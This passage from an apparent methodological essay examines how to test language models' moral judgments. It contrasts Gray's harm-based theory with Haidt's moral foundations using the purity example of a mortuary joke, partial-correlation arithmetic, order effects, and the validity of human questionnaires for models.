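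In the flag case, it is also unclear what P Varshney would give the nation if Ruth had named it as the victim. He argues that a corporation can't feel pain, so P for such a group is effectively zero. But he also writes that people who see no individual victim may treat society or the community as the victim. A nation could be either kind of group, so its P might be 0 or 0.7, and for Ruth that would decide whether the act is wrong at all.

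The formula also omits two of the three ingredients in the 2018 version of the theory, the norm violation and the judge's negative feelings. When a boxer knocks out an opponent in a legal match, he means to do it, the opponent is vulnerable and the punch causes the damage. With the same values as for Ruth's flag (0.9, 0.7 and 0.5), W is 0.315, yet most boxing fans see nothing wrong because he has broken no norm. Varshney could choose a very small k for boxing, but k would then have to represent norms as well as taboos and severity. The exponent can't represent the missing feelings, because it describes a whole culture and not how one person feels about one act.

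Zhou and colleagues have the opposite problem, because their prompt covers norms and emotions but does not include a numerical rating of harm. A tool that followed the 2018 theory more closely would collect separate ratings of the broken norm, the judge's own feelings, the agent's intention, the patient's vulnerability and the damage. It would collect the moral verdict in a separate conversation.

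## How the dispute changes the reading of a model's scores

On average, the 21 models that Kirgis tested rated impure acts as less wrong than Americans did. Gray's theory and Haidt's suggest different explanations. If the models judge as Gray thinks people do, they rate these acts as less harmful than people do. If they judge as Haidt thinks people do, they may agree with people about how harmful the acts are but give purity less weight.

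A mortuary assistant draws a moustache on a dead man's face as a private joke and wipes it off before anyone sees. The table gives invented ratings from 0 to 10. In Gray's version, wrongness equals harm. In Haidt's, it equals harm plus a weight times impurity, and the weight is 0.5 for people and 0 for the model.

| | Harm | Impurity | Wrongness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray's version: people | 5 | 6 | 5 |
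| Gray's version: model | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Haidt's version: people | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| Haidt's version: model | 2 | 6 | 2 |

The wrongness ratings are the same in both versions, so a test that collects only ratings can't show which version is right. But in Gray's version, people and the model disagree about whether anyone was hurt. A developer who wanted the model to predict people's verdicts could tell it that people see the dead man as a victim. In Haidt's version, that wouldn't help, because people and the model already agree about the harm.

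The versions also lead to different predictions about other acts. A model that doesn't count the dead as victims should be lenient towards a son who secretly breaks a promise to his dead mother, an act that has little to do with purity, but as strict as people are about an impure act with an obvious victim, such as spitting in a stranger's soup. A model that just underweights purity should condemn the broken promise as much as people do, but be too lenient about the soup.

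*Large Language Model Psychometrics* describes models as generally harm-avoidant. If Gray's theory fits them, a harm-avoidant model that scores low on purity must associate impure acts with few victims. Haidt's theory doesn't require this, because it treats purity as a moral concern separate from harm.

A low score can also have causes that neither version covers. The model might fail to recognize that drawing on a corpse is degrading, and so also give it a low impurity rating. On MFQ-1, it might score lower on purity for rejecting the general statement about disgusting but harmless acts, regardless of how it rated the mortuary assistant's act.

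### What a test of harm leaves out

If a developer tests a model only on harm, what the test misses depends on which theory is right and on who decides how much harm each act does.

| | If Gray is right | If Haidt is right |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed harm** | Victims whom the researcher did not think of | Those victims, and all condemnation that doesn't depend on a victim |
| **Perceived harm** | Mainly the effects of norms and feelings | The source of any condemnation that harm doesn't explain |

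Someone writing a fixed-harm test would probably leave out the mortuary story or mark it as harmless. A model that rated the joke acceptable would then lose no points, even if most people thought the assistant in the story had wronged the dead man.

Researchers' estimates of harm can differ a lot from other people's. For *PluriHarms* (2026), researchers generated 150 prompts with intended levels of harm from 0 to 1 and had 100 people rate how harmful each one was. The intended levels correlated at 0.59 with people's ratings. This is enough to show that the researchers had varied the harm successfully, but people still ranked many prompts quite differently from what the researchers intended. People disagreed with each other most about prompts of intermediate to high harm, so a single "correct" level of harm would hide that disagreement.

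Whichever theory is right, fixed-harm tests can also make the model's task easier by pointing out what matters morally, an objection Kilov, Hendy and colleagues raise in *Discerning What Matters* (2025). If a story states that the dead man's family will be distressed, the model doesn't have to work out that the family could be a victim.

If Gray is right, a perceived-harm test covers most of what matters. If Haidt is right, the test could show that people condemn the joke more than their harm ratings would predict. It couldn't show whether the extra condemnation came from concern for purity, respect for the family or the oddness of the act. And if every story were about violence or theft, the test might not show any extra condemnation.

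### Five ratings of the same acts

Asking the model to explain its verdict is an unreliable way to choose between the readings. MINT Lab describes a 2025 study in which Samway and colleagues tested more than 50 models on 640 variants of the trolley problem. The models appealed more to duties and rules when they reasoned before answering, and more to consequences when they explained their answers afterwards. A researcher who relied on the later explanations could easily conclude that harm had driven the verdicts.

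A better method is to collect several ratings of the same acts from both models and people:

- **Harm:** Whom does this hurt, if anyone, and how badly? The list of possible victims should include the dead, souls, gods and society.
- **Foundation violation:** How far does this degrade the body or soul? Separate questions would cover loyalty, authority and the other foundations.
- **Weirdness:** How unusual is this?
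- **Severity:** How serious is what happened, whether or not anyone is to blame?
- **Wrongness:** How morally wrong is this, on a scale with a marked neutral point?

A different group of people should answer each question, and the model should answer each one in a separate conversation, so that one answer can't influence the next.

Weirdness and severity are on the list because they confounded earlier comparisons between purity and harm. Severity overlaps with wrongness, so a researcher who statistically controlled for it might remove most of the condemnation that the study was supposed to explain. It is safer to use the severity ratings to choose harmful and impure acts that are about equally serious.

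The closest existing study, *Sparks of Rationality*, had no ratings of impurity or weirdness, so it can't show whether impurity adds anything to harm.

Testing models also requires some controls that aren't needed for people. *User identity conditions moral wrongness ratings in non-reasoning large language models* found that ratings of killing stayed near the top of the scale for nearly every type of user, while ratings of more contestable acts shifted more. Many purity stories involve contestable acts, so the description of the user should be the same in every prompt. *Value Entanglement* (2026) reports that some models conflate different kinds of good, and compares ratings of how moral an action is with ratings of how grammatical a sentence is. A researcher could add a few ungrammatical stories to check whether bad grammar leads a model to rate an act as worse.

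The two explanations of a low purity score predict different patterns across all five ratings. Gray's explanation fits if the model rates impure acts as less harmful than people do, and its verdicts match people's on acts that both rate as equally harmful. Haidt's fits better if the model and people agree about harm and impurity but the model is still more lenient. Lower harm ratings could also explain only part of the gap.

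### Separating harm from purity

The same ratings can show whether impurity helps to predict wrongness once harm is taken into account. The usual statistic is the *partial correlation*, the correlation that remains between two ratings after removing what a third rating predicts in each. For purity (*p*) and wrongness (*w*), controlling for harm (*h*), it is

r(pw, controlling for h) = (r_pw − r_hw × r_hp) / √((1 − r_hw²) × (1 − r_hp²))

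Suppose that, across many acts, harm correlates with wrongness at 0.80 and purity violation correlates with wrongness at 0.75. These two figures are invented. For the correlation between harm and purity, take 0.87, the figure that Schein and Gray cite. Then purity keeps

(0.75 − 0.80 × 0.87) / √((1 − 0.64) × (1 − 0.757)) = 0.054 / 0.296 ≈ 0.18

Swapping harm and purity in the formula leaves harm at 0.45 after controlling for purity. Harm seems to matter more, while purity still seems to matter a little, which would fit a moderate pluralist view.

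That conclusion assumes that the ratings contain no error. If the harm ratings have a respectable reliability of 0.85, correcting for the error means dividing each correlation that involves harm by √0.85, or about 0.92. Harm then correlates at 0.87 with wrongness and 0.94 with purity, and purity's partial correlation changes from 0.18 to about −0.42.

Purity's original 0.18 could therefore be an artifact of noisy harm ratings. Controlling for noisy ratings removes only part of the effect of harm, and impurity ratings reflect some of the remainder because they are closely related to harm. But −0.42 isn't believable either, because it would mean that, among equally harmful acts, people judge the more degrading ones to be less wrong.

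The correction can also favour purity, if the researcher applies it to the purity ratings instead.

| Rating corrected for a reliability of 0.85 | Purity, controlling for harm | Harm, controlling for purity |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.18 | 0.45 |
| Harm only | −0.42 | 0.73 |
| Purity only | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Both | Impossible | Impossible |

Correcting both ratings would make harm and purity correlate at 1.02, which is impossible because a correlation can't exceed 1. So the same data could support Gray, Haidt or neither, depending on which ratings the researcher considers noisy. A study should estimate the reliability of every rating and report how the result changes across the plausible range of reliabilities. In this example, purity's contribution disappears when the reliability of the harm ratings falls to 0.93.

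Asking a model the same question again is a poor way to estimate reliability, because many models repeat themselves almost exactly. Rewording the question is more informative. Repetition also can't make up for a small number of acts. To have an 80% chance of detecting a partial correlation of 0.18, a researcher would need about 240 acts, roughly twice the 116 vignettes Kirgis used.

The best remedy is to choose acts for which harm and impurity differ more. Suppose harm and impurity correlate at only 0.30, harm and wrongness still correlate at 0.80, and impurity and wrongness correlate at 0.45. The partial correlation between impurity and wrongness, controlling for harm, is then 0.37, and correcting the harm ratings lowers it only to 0.36.

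Gray could object that acts chosen this way would be strange, like the chicken story, so the design includes weirdness ratings. A thorough search might also find no degrading acts that people consider harmless. This would be evidence for Gray's view, because if harm and degradation were separate concerns, there would be no obvious reason for them always to occur together.

Even a reliable partial correlation wouldn't show whether harm ratings cause verdicts or the reverse. Researchers could test this by changing who seems to be a victim, for instance by adding to the story that the dead man had asked to have his face painted.

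### Does a model have a stable weight for purity?

Haidt's explanation of a low purity score depends on the model giving purity a fairly stable weight. Wasson, Song and colleagues tested this in *Do large language models rank moral values?* (November 2026) by asking five models to choose the worse of two violations. They used vignettes at six levels of severity and presented every pair in both orders, which gave 12 sets of choices per model.

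A ranking requires *transitivity*, so a model that treats impurity as worse than disloyalty and disloyalty as worse than disobedience should also treat impurity as worse than disobedience. In 36 of the 60 sets, the models' majority choices fitted a single ranking. Only eight sets did so with probabilities of at least 90% for every pair, and six of those came from GPT-5.2.

Reversing the order of the two stories changed the ranking, or how the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. Purity's position varied the most, from the worst violation in some sets to the mildest in others.

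These problems disappeared when Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices over all 12 sets. Four of the five models then ranked the violations in nearly the same order, with physical harm worst, purity second or third, and disloyalty last. Most people in an earlier study also put physical harm first and disloyalty last. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking did not match the ranking from any single set.

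Suppose a model picks the impure act as worse 80% of the time when that act comes first, but only 30% of the time when it comes second. The model's choice depends mostly on the order, but the average of 55% looks like a slight tendency to treat impurity as worse.

Changes between levels of severity are less of a problem, since the stories are different. Gray would even expect them, because two impure acts can differ greatly in how much harm they seem to do. But neither theory explains why the ranking of the same two acts should reverse when they are presented in a different order.

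People's moral choices can also change with the order of the options. Wasson and colleagues took their probabilities from the first token of each answer, with the models' reasoning switched off. *Sparks of Rationality* found that models that reason before answering follow transitivity and other rules of rational choice more consistently. The instability may therefore be much smaller in ordinary use of current models, but researchers should measure it before interpreting an average purity score as the weight a model gives to purity.

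### Foundations as a checklist

If Gray is right, perceived harm drives every moral verdict, and purity and loyalty are not separate mechanisms. Haidt's list can still help researchers decide what to put in a test, because people condemn desecration, betrayal and disobedience. A test made up of trolley problems and robberies would show little about how a model judges those acts.

Haidt's list can be useful as a checklist even if it is incomplete. If any norm can become moral once people connect it with a victim, as Gray thinks, no list of five or six foundations will cover everything, and Haidt's own group has considered adding ownership and wastefulness. But researchers can combine the list with others. For example, they could cross the six foundations of MFQ-2 with Womick and colleagues' four groups of possible victims: the environment, the "othered", the powerful and the divine. That gives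 24 combinations, including some that a test author might otherwise forget, such as an impure act against the environment, like dumping sewage in a sacred river.

A more serious objection is that a checklist easily turns back into a theory. Once a researcher averages a model's scores on 20 stories under the heading "purity", readers will treat the average as a trait of the model. To prevent this, the researcher could report results separately for particular kinds of act, such as treatment of corpses, sexual conduct and treatment of religious objects. A model might judge the treatment of corpses strictly but sexual conduct leniently, and an average for purity would then describe neither.

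### A valid test for people may not be valid for models

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue against interpreting models' scores on human tests as human traits. They give the example of a heart-rate monitor strapped to a robot arm, which may display a number, but a reading of 0 wouldn't mean that the robot was dead. Test developers choose and check items by studying how people's answers vary, so researchers have to test for measurement invariance between people and models before comparing their scores.

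Research on personality tests gives reason to doubt a model's scores. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes a 2023 study in which three models tended to agree with both statements and their opposites, which shifted their answers by up to 1.5 points. The models' answers also did not group into the expected factors, even where Cronbach's alpha, a measure of internal consistency, seemed acceptable.

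A model that agrees with everything will appear to care about purity, because agreement with any of the six purity items in MFQ-1 raises its purity score. A low score is harder to explain by a habit of agreeing, so it is somewhat more trustworthy than a high one.

Human tests may still work on models, because models learn from human writing. A purity score that predicts what a model does is useful even if the model has nothing like a human sense of purity. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* by giving MFQ-1 to 17 models and comparing their scores with the advice they gave on everyday dilemmas.

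Some results were encouraging. As among people, higher authority scores went with higher benevolent sexism scores across models (a correlation of 0.43). Benevolent sexism is the belief that women are pure and need men's protection. But reversing the order of the answer options left only 40% to 72% of a model's MFQ-1 answers unchanged. And for all five foundations, the correlation between the scores and the advice was either negative or weakly positive.

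The result for purity doesn't rule out a better test of it. Jung and colleagues measured how often each model's advice favoured purity in 44 purity dilemmas, including one about whether to confront a friend who refuses to shower. For 14 of the 16 models in this comparison, the share was between 49% and 57%. Even a good questionnaire would have trouble predicting such small differences. The shower dilemma is also a poor match for questionnaire items about God and chastity. The study does show that nobody should use MFQ-1 to predict a model's advice without further evidence.

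Coppolillo and Ferrara (2026), in *MOSAIC*, compared MFQ-2 with other questionnaires and found that many relationships seen in people were missing or reversed in models. For example, support for equality on MFQ-2 correlated negatively with egalitarianism on another test. But they tested only three models, five times each, and each model gave nearly the same answers every time, so the correlations depend on little more than three independent points. With three points, two unrelated scores will correlate more strongly than 0.7, positively or negatively, about half the time. The reversals are therefore weak evidence of incoherent values.

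Perceived harm needs validating in models as much as purity does. If a model rates the mortuary joke 2 out of 10 for harm, it might have estimated what happened to a victim, or it might only be repeating how people usually talk about pranks. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) proposes looking for a "computational analog", which has the same role in a model as the psychological concept has in people, though the mechanism may differ. For perceived harm, that would be something in the model that responds to the agent's intention, the victim's vulnerability and the damage, and that changes the verdict when researchers alter it. For purity, it would be something that responds to degradation and affects the verdict even when the estimate of harm stays the same. Neither would have to be innate, although innateness is part of Haidt's theory about people.

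### Matching people's mistakes

Many tests count agreement with people as success. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar observe in *Beyond Verdicts* that existing evaluations focus mainly on whether models match human judgments. Agreement is a sensible goal for a model meant to predict people's opinions, but it doesn't show that those opinions are correct.

Gray's theory implies that people can be wrong about who gets hurt. In Varshney's mathematical version, people who condemn an act with no visible victim "invent a patient node" to complete the dyad of agent and patient. An AI system that reproduced this step would invent the same victims. If a model were scored against the judgments of a village that blamed witches for sick cattle, it could score perfectly by naming an innocent woman as the culprit.

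Varshney also includes the Knobe effect. In the standard example, a chief executive starts a profitable programme and says he doesn't care what it does to the environment. People tend to say he harmed the environment intentionally if it suffers, but not that he helped it intentionally if it benefits. A model that matched these judgments would attribute different intentions to him in the two cases, although his attitude was the same.

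People can also overlook real victims. Participants who had eaten beef, for example, attributed less of a mind to cows. A model that rated cows' suffering higher than these participants did would score lower for disagreeing with them, even if it was right.

Agreement doesn't show why a model reached its verdict, either. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the difficulty of telling whether a model is reasoning about a moral question or reproducing patterns from its training data, which Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem. A model could copy people's verdicts on the mortuary joke without estimating harm or impurity.

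Many claims about harm are factual, so researchers can check them, such as whether a chemical kills fish or a sterilized cockroach leaves germs in a glass of juice. They could score a model's factual claims against the evidence and report its agreement with people's moral judgments separately. On questions of value, a defender of these tests can fairly argue that there are no agreed correct answers, and that a developer who overrules the public is only substituting the developer's own morality.

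If Gray is right, correcting people's factual mistakes about victims should change many of their moral judgments, so a model with more accurate beliefs about harm should sometimes disagree with them. If Haidt is right, some condemnation doesn't depend on any belief about victims, so no fact about harm could show it to be mistaken. Even on Gray's theory, some beliefs about victims can't be checked. Nobody can test whether eating chicken harms a dead father's soul, so a model's score on that story only shows whose beliefs its answer matches.
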